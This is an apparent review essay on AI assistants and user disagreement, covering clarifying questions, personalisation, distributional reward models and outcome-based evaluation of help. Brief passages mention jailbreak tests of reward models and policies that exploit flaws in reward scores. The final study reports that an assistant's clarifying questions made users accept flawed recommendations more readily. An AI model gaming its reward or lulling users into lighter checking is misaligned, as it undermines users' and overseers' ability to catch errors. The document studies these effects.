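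Asking is meant to work for new users, but repeated questions become tiresome. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes agents that clarify ambiguous requests before acting and keep an explicit memory for each user. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant should also track why it is unsure. If it has often seen a person dim the lights in the same situation, it could dim them without asking. If it is relying on what other people do, it should suggest or ask, even when the predicted probability is the same. If someone's choices really vary, more questions won't reveal a fixed preference, so the assistant should stop asking and pick an option that is easy to reverse.

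### Training an agent to ask in the way each user wants

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained these skills directly. They used a language model to make precise software problems and research questions vague, shortening the software requests from an average of 194 words to 11. The agent could recover the missing details by asking a user simulator, a language model that played the user and could see the original request.

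Each simulated user had one of 20 interaction preferences. Twelve appeared in training, such as wanting no questions, wanting at least three, answering only multiple-choice questions, or wanting the agent to try the task before asking. The other eight, reserved for testing, were mostly odd rules of form, such as asking in Italian, in capital letters or with a joke. The agent's reward for each session had three parts:

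R = productivity + proactivity + personalisation

The productivity part measures success at the task. The proactivity part adds 0.05 if every question is easy, meaning that the original request contains the answer. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user has to think about but can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would take real work to answer, such as searching the code. The personalisation part adds 0.05 if the agent fully follows the user's preference. Otherwise it subtracts 0.1 for each question that is too wordy for a user who likes concise ones, but 1 for asking anything of a user who wants no questions.

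These penalties can outweigh the reward for the task. Suppose the agent solves a problem perfectly, for a productivity reward of 1, after asking one easy question. The total is 1 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.95 if the user wanted a shorter question, but 1 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.05, little better than failing, if the user wanted no questions.

The researchers then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The table gives results on vague software requests, where the agent had to find which functions in the code needed changing. The task score rewards finding the right functions and penalizes naming wrong ones.

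| Reward used in training | Task score | Sessions with low user effort | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Productivity only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Productivity and personalisation | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Productivity and proactivity | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on task success alone made the agent much better at the task but worse at following preferences. The full reward kept nearly all of the task improvement and raised preference-following from 69% to 89%. It scored lower on effort than a version trained without the preference goal, and lower on preferences than a version trained without the effort goal, so the two goals conflict to some extent. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on research questions, where preference-following fell from 65% to 48% with the productivity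 reward alone and rose to 77% with all three rewards.

The preference score counts only sessions in which the agent asked something, so it leaves out every session in which the agent correctly asked nothing of a user who wanted no questions. The 20 preferences cover only whether and how to ask, not unrequested suggestions or acting without approval, so the study addresses one part of initiative. The study also rewards the agent for following a stated preference, which is easier than working out an unstated one. A new user would have to state their preference, although the agent did improve on the eight preferences left out of training.

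The agent also had to be trained to ask good questions. Just letting the starting model ask questions did not improve its work. In a preliminary run without the bonuses and penalties, the agent asked 4.7 questions per session, and 51% were good. With them, it asked 1.1, and 93% were good. When requests were already precise, the success rate on the full task of repairing the code fell slightly, from about 56% to 53%.

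Sun and colleagues also ran a human study, in which 33 people with programming experience worked with three agents on 100 software tasks. The trained agent's overall rating averaged 3.75, compared with 3.45 for its starting model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems, while GPT-5 solved 85%. The starting model solved 70%, so the trained agent's higher rating than that model probably came from the interaction. The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, and participants called the number of questions about right in 79%. They said it had followed the preferences in 68% of sessions, more often than either of the other agents. Some complained of generic or excessive questions.

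Nobody in the human study used an agent trained without the personalisation reward, so the higher rating may reflect better questions for everyone rather than a better fit to each person. Participants' comments mention required formats, such as multiple choice, which suggests that they were judging the agent against assigned preferences rather than their own.

### How accurate the fit has to be

In the previous section's example of casual users and experts, fitting answer length to each user would raise the average value above that of any single default. The 60% who are casual users would get long answers, worth 0.6 to them, and the 40% who are experts would get brief ones, worth 0.9, for an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best single default, brief answers for everyone, averages 0.66.

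Now suppose the assistant misidentifies a share e of each group. A misidentified casual user loses 0.1 and a misidentified expert loses 0.7, so the average value becomes:

0.72 − e × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72 − 0.34e

Fitting beats the best default only if e is below 0.06/0.34, or about 18%. The long default that pooled training produced in the first version of the example yields only 0.44, so fitting would beat that default even if it misidentified 80% of users.

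How much users lose from the assistant's mistakes matters more than how many mistakes it makes. Suppose the assistant shows each new user both kinds of answer once, then always gives the kind they picked. If users waver as the raters did, 39% of casual users and 4% of experts will pick the answer they value less. The assistant then misjudges about 25% of users, more than the break-even share, but the average value is still 0.69 because most of the mistakes fall on casual users, who lose little. The gain over giving everyone brief answers is about 0.026 per conversation. If comparing the answers takes time and attention worth 0.1 to each user, the gain makes up for it after four conversations.

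Now suppose anyone who gets the wrong answer can ask for the other, and that asking reduces the value they get by c, where c is less than 0.1. Fitting then yields 0.72 − c × e. The long default, which is the better default when c is this small, yields 0.72 − 0.4c. Fitting now beats the default as long as the assistant misjudges fewer than 40% of users, but the possible gain is smaller. With c = 0.05, even perfect fitting adds only 0.02. Personalisation helps most where mistakes are hard to correct, as with unwanted changes to a project, but wrong guesses also do the most damage there.

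### Privacy and stereotypes

The records an assistant uses to infer a preference for short answers may be sensitive, even though the preference itself hardly is. Gârbacea warns that models can predict political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from seemingly innocent preferences about style and content. A detailed profile could also help a company manipulate its users, or gradually steer their preferences toward what suits it.

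Gârbacea's remedies include collecting only what personalisation needs, and letting users view, correct and delete what the assistant has learned. Federated learning, which keeps raw data on users' own devices, can also help, as can differential privacy, which adds noise so that results reveal little about any individual. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details before training, and point out that people could edit a written summary. Editing gives users real control if the summary is the only personal information the model receives, whereas a learned code offers no comparable way to remove one detail.

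For verbosity and approval settings, the best way to protect privacy may be to infer very little about users. A menu choice reveals almost nothing else about a person, while a full conversation history reveals a great deal and, according to the PRISM evidence, does little to predict which answers they will prefer. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against inferred profiles than against personalisation itself.

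Stereotyping is a particular risk with new users, because the assistant may know only their age, sex or occupation. Suppose 70% of people in a demographic group are casual users and 30% are experts. If the assistant gives the whole group the long answers that the majority prefers, the average value is 0.48, compared with 0.62 for brief answers. With these values, brief answers are better for any group in which more than one person in eight is an expert, so knowing someone's group would seldom improve the decision. The experts in a mostly casual group would also suffer nearly all the harm from the stereotype.

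Real demographic data has not helped much either, since adding it made predictions of PRISM ratings slightly worse. P-DPO's generic code avoids the problem for new users by treating them as members of the whole population. An and colleagues propose that an assistant tell users when a suggestion rests mostly on other people's behaviour, and offer a simple reply such as "not true for me". Participants surveyed by Kirk and colleagues were more favourable to methods that ask for their preferences than to methods that infer them from demographics, past chats or psychological profiles.

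## The case for keeping disagreement in the reward model

An assistant can allow for disagreement among users without learning anything about the user it is helping. If people usually disagree about how long the answer to a request should be, the assistant can give a short answer and offer more, or ask which the user wants. This works from the first message and needs no profile, so it avoids most of the privacy problems of personalisation. It also works when a user's wishes change. Someone may want a full explanation on Monday and a one-line fix on Friday, and a profile will not suit both requests.

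To train one assistant for users who disagree about how much help they want, a developer needs a reward model that represents the disagreement. A distributional reward model does so by predicting a spread of scores for each response.

Keeping the spread can also protect compromises that a pooled vote would reject. In the running example, the 60% of users who are casual value a long answer at 0.6 and a brief one at 0.5, while the 40% who are experts value them at 0.2 and 0.9. Suppose a layered answer, which opens with the short version and puts the details below, is worth 0.57 to casual users and 0.85 to experts. Its average value, 0.68, is the highest of the three, but pooled training ranks the long answer first because 60% of raters prefer it to either alternative. A reward model that had learned how much people value each answer would rank the layered one first.

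### What a single score does with a divided pair

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from a small Llama model, and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers from each collection. One model predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed which was better, and by 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. The gap was 1.34 when each answer had a rater who significantly preferred it, so the model favoured one answer almost as strongly when raters were sharply divided as when they agreed.

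The researchers then checked whether a small gap could at least identify divided pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing.

Training the reward model on every rater's label instead of the majority's made its confidence no better at separating divided pairs from agreed ones, because the model became less confident overall. On MultiPref, the average predicted chance of the favoured answer winning fell from 79% to 67% for agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% for ties.

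A large reward model from Nvidia did worst, scoring 0.400. Reversing the rule, so that a large gap signals disagreement, would raise its score to 0.600. The original score may be so low because answers that divide people often differ a lot, as the 53-word and 356-word necklace answers did, while raters can agree about smaller differences in quality.

DPO has a similar problem even though it has no separate reward model. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked the margin between preferred and rejected answers during DPO training on conflicting preferences. The margin grew for the majority's choices but stayed negative and kept falling for the minority's.

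### A bell curve for each answer

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two distributional reward models. One gives each answer a normal distribution of scores, with a mean and a variance. The other assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. Zhang and colleagues adapted both to use more of what raters had said.

In their mean-and-variance model, answer A has a mean score μ_A and a standard deviation s_A, and answer B has μ_B and s_B. (Here s is a standard deviation, not the sharpness of raters' choices.) A rater's verdict depends on the difference between the two scores, which also follows a bell curve:

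r_A − r_B ~ Normal(mean = μ_A − μ_B, variance = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B)

The correlation ρ allows for raters who judge both answers alike. Fixed boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 then turn the difference into a verdict. The table shows two pairs in which A leads by 0.5 on average and ρ is zero. Both answers have a standard deviation of 1 in the first pair and 0.3 in the second.

| Verdict | Score difference | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
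|---|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1.5 or more | 24% | 1% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 26% | 49% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 26% | 49% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 16% | 1% |
| B significantly better | −1.5 or less | 8% | 0% |

The average lead is the same, but about a quarter of raters prefer B in the first pair and almost none do in the second. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so the predicted shares match the raters' verdicts as closely as possible. The 2023 version used only which answer won, ignoring ties and strength of preference.

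A second model predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as divisive when it predicts that both 1s and 5s are likely. Training it requires data in which raters scored each answer separately, so only HelpSteer2 was suitable.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
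| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five classes | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The graded version predicted raters' choices as accurately as the best Bradley-Terry model and was clearly better at detecting disagreement, as measured by AUROC. Developers can therefore add a spread to the scores without making them worse at predicting choices.

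Detection is still weak, however. If a developer sets the five-class model's threshold so that it flags 20% of agreed pairs, it will also flag about 38% of divided pairs, assuming the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Since sharply divided pairs make up 15% of HelpSteer2, only about a quarter of the flagged pairs would be divided. An assistant that asked a question after every flag would usually ask about something people agree on.

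The highest divisiveness scores may be more trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues ran the five-class model on answers to requests in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, and read the 50 requests it rated most divisive. In 21, the answers differed over whether to comply, and in 8 the request had several reasonable readings. They didn't count disagreements about length, so this check doesn't show whether the model can find requests that divide people over verbosity.

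The model's treatment of correlation may suit length particularly badly. It sets the correlation, ρ, to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1, so ρ can't be negative. But people who like long answers more than average tend to like brief ones less. In the running example, the correlation is −1 and the difference between the two answers' scores has a standard deviation of 0.39. If ρ were zero, the same spread in each answer's score would give a standard deviation of only 0.28, so the model would either underestimate the disagreement or overestimate the spread for each answer to compensate.

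### Why choices alone can't fix the spread

The 2023 model's difficulties have a mathematical cause. If raters only choose between answers and the scores are independent, the bell curves give:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ turns a number into a probability, like the logistic function. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the fraction unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every mean. A large difference in means with a wide spread therefore predicts the same choices as a small difference with a narrow spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) call this non-identifiability in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, meaning that no amount of choice data can show which description is right.

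Because raters compare only answers to the same request, the scale could even differ from one request to the next. Choices alone therefore can't show whether people care more about length in medical answers than in gift advice. Data on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another helps, because the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 set a scale for the difference between two answers.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with anchor labels, which record whether each answer passes a low quality threshold and a high one. If τ is a threshold, the expected share of judgments above it is:

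share above τ = Φ((μ − τ) / s)

Two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for the mean μ and standard deviation s. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If raters mostly call an answer middling, with 84% of judgments placing it above the first threshold and 16% above the second, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. If raters split between good and bad, with 60% of judgments above the first threshold and 40% above the second, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is nearly 2.

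In tests on four datasets where several raters judged each pair, adding anchors generally improved accuracy. For a small model trained on MultiPref, one version was 80.4% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. But on a benchmark of human preferences, it was slightly less accurate than Bradley-Terry, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%.

These gains may come partly from the source of the anchors. Fang and colleagues took one score per answer from a stronger reward model or an AI judge and cut the range of scores at two points, instead of asking several people whether each answer passed the thresholds. This gives the smaller model extra information about quality, but the labels contain no human disagreement. The resulting spread may measure how hard that score is to predict more than how much people differ. Labels from several human raters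 would be a better test of the idea, and the mathematics would stay the same.

### Reward functions that vote like the raters

Even a correct spread for each answer doesn't show whether the users who like one answer also like the other. In the running example, the long and brief answers both have a standard deviation of 0.196. Suppose the 40% of users who value the brief answer at 0.9 all belong to the 60% who value the long one at 0.6. Neither answer's spread changes, but the share of users who prefer the brief answer rises from 40% to 80%.

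A set of complete reward functions avoids this problem, because each function scores both answers. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, ask that the functions vote as the raters do:

calibration error = average of (share of functions preferring A − share of raters preferring A)²

If seven raters in ten prefer the explained fix, reward functions holding 70% of the weight should score it higher. The method requires the split on each pair but not the raters' identities. It trains one reward function on the observed shares, then trains each further function on the remaining error, adjusting the weights as it goes.

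The researchers proved that the number of functions needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of raters, and that dropping functions with extreme views reduces accuracy only slightly. In their main test, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, two to four functions were enough to beat the lowest error a single function can reach, which it gets by always voting with the majority. When raters split seven to three, that minimum is 0.3² = 0.09, while three equally weighted functions that vote two to one have an error of about 0.001.

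Predicting that 70% of people will prefer a response is a fairly weak argument for using a set of reward functions, because a single Bradley-Terry model makes the same prediction when it scores that response 0.85 higher than the alternative. A stronger argument is that each function represents a consistent point of view, so a developer can train a separate policy on each one. Within each collection, the functions ranked 100 possible responses to new requests differently, so they weren't copies of one another.

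The points of view may not belong to real people, though. Suppose 60% of raters prefer long answers and 60% prefer lists. The share who prefer both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and separate comparisons of length and format can't narrow this range. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim to match the votes without recovering the groups behind them. A user choosing among the resulting assistants might find one that suits their taste in length but not in format.

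### Scores with several peaks

A bell curve has one peak, in the middle, so it describes two camps poorly. In the running example, the long answer's mean value is 0.44, but nobody values it at 0.44. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bell curve with a method better known from image generators. A small network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the request and the answer, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several.

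The main test of disagreement compared the model's predicted helpfulness scores with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. The predicted scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of answers whose human ratings were at most one point apart, and for 55.5% of those with a wider range. The share was 63.2% for answers that received both low and high ratings. The model's predicted distribution was also about 22% closer to the distribution of human ratings than a single distribution used for every answer.

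The pattern is real but has many exceptions, since more than a third of the answers on which raters nearly agreed still produced several clusters. Each answer had only three to five ratings, so some of the human "camps" are probably due to chance. For ratings of correctness, the model beat the single shared distribution on one measure of distance but was slightly worse on the other two.

### What an assistant can do with the spread

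A developer could train the policy to maximise the mean, which favours the brief answer by 0.66 to 0.44 if the reward model has learned how much people value each answer. This would correct the pooled vote, but everyone would still get the same style. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that take diverse preferences into account and then reduce the acceptable alternatives to one target.

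A more cautious rule maximises a low quantile, the score that most people's valuations reach or exceed. At the 20th percentile, the brief answer is worth 0.5 and the long one 0.2, so the rule picks the brief answer. In the reversed population, where the casual users have the strong preference, the two values swap and the rule picks the long answer. The votes are 60 to 40 in both cases, so the rule can succeed only if the reward model learned from separate scores or some other evidence of how strong the preferences are.

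The choice of percentile matters a good deal. If experts made up 15% of users instead of 40%, the 20th percentile would not reflect their preferences, and the rule would choose the long answer even though the brief one would still have a slightly higher average value. The rule can also favour bland answers. An answer worth 0.52 to everyone would beat the brief answer at the 20th percentile, although its average value is 0.14 lower.

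Caution has worked best where a bad answer can do serious harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 25% of cases. Their categorical model did so in 32% when it ranked responses by mean score, but in only 13% when it ranked them by 1st-percentile score. Its accuracy on helpfulness judgments was 66.2% with either rule, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

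The gains are smaller for everyday quality. Wang and colleagues ranked answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which improved the choice of the best answer by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. This rule would not change how the long and brief answers rank against each other, because it subtracts the same amount from both.

The assistant could also sample styles in proportion to their support. For casual users and experts, this gives the same result as random dictatorship, an average value of 0.53, compared with 0.66 for always being brief. Sampling makes more sense when variety is the purpose, as in brainstorming or simulating a survey. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions. On questions it had not seen, the average distance from the human answers fell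 from 0.22 to 0.13. But a version trained on a quiz show's survey questions had side effects, cutting off about a third of its short stories early and often telling jokes without punchlines.

Developers can also preserve variety when they select training data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) repeatedly retrained a small model on a selection of its own outputs. Selecting with a balanced mix of helpfulness and safety rewards kept the model competitive on both and preserved more varied wording. But the experiment had two known objectives, and a developer whose users disagree about length may not know how many different preferences they have.

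The most natural use of the spread is to decide when to ask users what they want. Suppose asking reduces the value to each user by a and always leads to the right answer. The average value is then 0.72 − a, which is higher than that of the brief default if a is below 0.06. If users really disagree in only a quarter of the cases where the assistant asks, it asks three useless questions for each useful one, and the limit falls to about 0.015. The assistant could instead give the long answer and let dissatisfied users ask for a shorter one. This yields 0.72 − 0.4c, where c is the value a user loses by having to correct the assistant, so asking first is better only if a is below 0.4c.

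This condition will often fail for length, because c is small. It is much easier to meet for unrequested changes to a project, where c is far larger, so the case for asking is strongest for proactivity. However, these reward models were trained on ratings of written answers, not unrequested actions.

Some evidence suggests that a spread of scores can show when to hold back. Wang and colleagues had their model skip the 30% of comparisons it was least certain about. On one test of helpfulness, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. In a real conversation, an assistant might ask or offer alternatives when it is this uncertain.

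Finally, developers can use the spread to find the pairs people disagree on and drop them from training, so that the assistant learns only from pairs they agree on. In the running example, this would remove the pressure towards long answers, but the policy would keep its initial mix of lengths. An even mix would have an average value of 0.55.

An experiment on toxic language suggests that discarding disagreement can also waste a lot of information. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, handling disagreement in five ways.

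| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Some of these differences reflect the amount of data. Raters gave identical scores to only about 15% of responses, so the version trained only on those responses had far fewer examples. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, because both reduce several ratings to one label. Averaging did much better than majority voting, and nearly as well as keeping every rating. This is good evidence against majority labels, but weaker evidence that a model needs the full spread of ratings.

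### Taste, error and ignorance

A wide spread can have causes other than taste. If one rater notices that a repair appears to work only because it deletes the check, and another doesn't, their scores will differ as much as if they disagreed about length. An assistant that treated this as a difference in taste might offer the user a choice between a correct repair and a broken one. Zhang and colleagues found errors behind some of the disagreement in both of their collections.

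Several projects have improved their models by treating disputed labels as mistakes. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 raters was and gave less weight to those with low estimates. A model trained this way won 44.4% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, up from 39.3% with ordinary DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports better results on almost all benchmarks after dropping pairs whose labels conflicted with a separate reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a filter reversed some labels, and human checkers agreed with 92% of the reversals.

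These results show that cleaning the data can help, but not that all the discarded judgments were errors. An expert who consistently prefers brief answers may look unreliable because their ratings will often contradict a model trained mostly on casual users. Removing that expert's ratings would then improve the score on a benchmark that rewards the majority's taste.

The spread can also reflect gaps in what the model has learned, which are easier to separate out. *AERO* (2026) compares the predictions of several versions of a reward model. Suppose one version gives answer A a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, but each prediction is fairly confident, so much of the uncertainty comes from the model not having learned enough. If both versions predict 50%, the uncertainty lies in the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*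 (2026) likewise measures disagreement among models separately from disagreement among human annotators.

More training data should reduce the reward model's uncertainty from limited data, but it won't show whether the remaining disagreement among raters comes from taste or error. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes two assumptions about that disagreement. The more common one puts all the randomness in the labels, treating them as noisy readings of one true score. The other treats the score itself as random. The seven-to-three split among raters is compatible with both, so a developer needs other evidence, such as whether the same raters change their answers when asked again or shown what they missed.

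Passing moods are less of a problem here than in personalisation. PRISM showed variation between conversations with the same person, which a user profile can't capture. That variation can still help an assistant decide whether to offer more detail, because the decision depends only on whether wishes vary, not on whether they vary between people or from day to day.

### From the scores to the assistant's behaviour

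Most of this research models rewards but does not train assistants on them. Zhang and colleagues leave training on distributional rewards to future work, and Halpern and colleagues ranked ready-made responses as a substitute for training separate policies. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) likewise criticizes related methods for concentrating on modelling rewards rather than on the policy.

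Fang and colleagues generated several responses to each of 500 requests, picked one with their reward model, and had a larger reward model grade the choice. Picking by a lower quantile led to better grades than picking by the mean. They also trained a small policy on their scores. Its grades stayed high throughout training, while policies trained on majority labels or on bell curves without anchors soon deteriorated as they learned to exploit flaws in the scores.

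Wang and colleagues trained one assistant with their diffusion reward model and two others with ordinary reward models. All three started at 59.4 on a conversation benchmark. The first reached 74.8, while the other two reached 73.6 and 71.5. The diffusion model's reward is usually the mean of its sampled scores, so this advantage probably comes more from a better average than from any use of the disagreement.

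Both experiments measured general quality, but not whether the assistant asked questions more often when people disagreed, put the short version first, or served the minority better. Even a good reward model might not produce these changes if the starting policy rarely asked questions. A direct test would train two assistants from the same starting policy and the same ratings, but use the spread in the ratings for only one of them. People with known and differing tastes would then use both assistants. The researchers would count how often each assistant asked a question and how often the question was needed, and measure how satisfied each group of users was.

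## The case for judging help by its effects instead of by ratings

Pooled training, personalisation and distributional reward models all optimise for how much people like an answer when they see it. But people can like help that serves them badly, and estimating their preferences more accurately then only makes the assistant give them that help more reliably.

Take the student with the failing test. The student values a complete repair at 0.9 and a hint at 0.6. After a complete repair the student can fix the next test alone 30% of the time, and after a hint 50% of the time. A perfectly personalised assistant would always supply the complete repair. Whether that is the better help depends on v, the value of being able to work alone:

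total value = value now + v × chance of fixing the next test alone

The repair is worth 0.9 + 0.3v and the hint 0.6 + 0.5v, so the hint is better if v is above 1.5. The value of v may be close to zero for a programmer an hour from a release and much higher for a student who will sit an exam without an assistant. Someone still has to decide which effects matter, so this approach still depends on people's preferences, but on what they want to achieve instead of which answer they like.

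To train an assistant on the effects of its help, a developer would give users different kinds of help at random, measure a result later, and train the reward model to predict that result instead of a rating. The developer needs to assign the help at random because users who ask for hints may already be more eager to learn than users who ask for answers.

### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known evidence that help can backfire comes from a school trial reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). Nearly a thousand high school students practised mathematics with one of two AI tutors, or with neither, and then took an exam without help. Both tutors used GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would simply give the answer, while GPT Tutor had prompts that told it to guide students with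 hints. The trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes from the ninth to eleventh grades and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (free answers) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (guided hints) | 127% higher | About the same |

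These are relative changes, so if students without AI averaged 60 points on the exam, those who had used GPT Base would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues found that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own.

A developer who judged the tools by practice grades would have ranked GPT Base above no AI, but the exam grades put them in the opposite order. So replacing ratings with success at the task isn't enough. Sun and colleagues' productivity reward, for example, measures how well the work turns out while the agent is helping, as the practice grades did.

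The trial is stronger evidence against giving answers freely than for giving hints. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, notes that GPT Tutor removed nearly all of the harm but did not raise exam grades. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice as students with no AI, but learned no more. GPT Tutor both withheld answers and used guidance from teachers, so the results can't show which of these prevented the harm.

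### What later trials add

Much more research now exists, though little of it can establish cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a repository of 1,686 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), a Stanford University review from the AI Hub for Education. Only 52 of the papers met their standard for strong causal evidence, and 42 of those examined tools that students use.

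Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Brazilian undergraduates with access to AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. US college students who used AI mainly to draft essays wrote better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote an essay without it. In other trials, US college students who used general chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI.

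The review also describes several studies from the United States and Germany in which AI made undergraduates' work feel easier or more pleasant but did not improve what they learned. Those students would have favoured the AI in their ratings, and a developer who trained on those ratings would have had no sign that the AI hadn't improved learning.

A newer trial complicates the case for hints. Cao and colleagues gave 199 US college students feedback from GPT-5. One group immediately received the correct answer with an explanation. The other received encouragement, prompts and hints first, and the answer only later. The students who got hints felt more encouraged and independent, and reported more mental effort, but the students who got immediate answers scored higher on the final test. A developer who had read only the Turkish trial might have withheld answers from these students and taught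 them less.

The trials differ in several ways that could explain this, including the students' age, the subject and the source of the guidance. In Cao and colleagues' study, the AI wrote its own hints, and the immediate answers came with explanations. The result weakens the case for deciding from first principles which help is good for people more than it weakens the case for measuring effects, because neither the students' feelings nor a plausible theory of teaching identified the better version.

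### When guidance stops helping

The effect of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. Guidance that helps novices can hinder people with more knowledge, a pattern psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. They usually attribute it to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. An explanation gives a novice a way to organise the problem, but an expert already has one and must spend attention reading the explanation and matching it to what they know. In experiments published in 1998, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller found that inexperienced electrical trainees learned more from circuit diagrams with explanations built in, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagrams alone.

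A single default can be a problem even when the developer judges help by its effects. If detailed explanations raised casual users' later test scores by 8 points and lowered experts' by 4, and 60% of users were casual, the average gain would be 3.2 points (0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4). A developer who looked only at that average would give everyone detailed explanations and make the experts worse off. Giving them only to casual users would raise the average gain to 4.8 points. Judging help by its effects can therefore favour personalisation too, but the assistant would need to adapt to users' knowledge rather than their preferences.

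For experts, ratings and effects may often agree, since an expert who asks for a brief answer may be avoiding an explanation that would get in the way. Novices are the harder case, because the explanation they avoid may be one that would help them.

Evidence of the effect with AI assistants is still limited. In a trial that Walker and colleagues describe, 179 undergraduates studied machine learning for three days with ChatGPT or with other resources. ChatGPT improved scores, with no clear difference in gains by prior knowledge. A meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found slightly larger benefits for solving problems than for acquiring knowledge. That would fit the effect, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the analysis compared tasks rather than novices and experts.

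### Questions that please users and lower their guard

When users disagree about how much help they want, asking them seems safe, and they often like it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested what happens after the question. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the brief. For example, a recommended lock might be one the user could install without help, but it would arrive after the installation deadline.

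| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing each recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed recommendations where the user named the flaw | 38% | 30% |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. People who answered questions also accepted 60% of flawed recommendations unchanged when the flaw was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in a part it hadn't asked about. They may have thought the assistant had already dealt with that part, or the recommendation may have seemed right because it followed their own choice. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

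Some of the lighter checking was reasonable. The questions let the assistant fit its recommendation to each person, and requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of cases to 11%. People also remained about as good at telling correct recommendations from flawed ones. The gap in acceptance between the two was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. The questions changed how readily people accepted recommendations of either kind.

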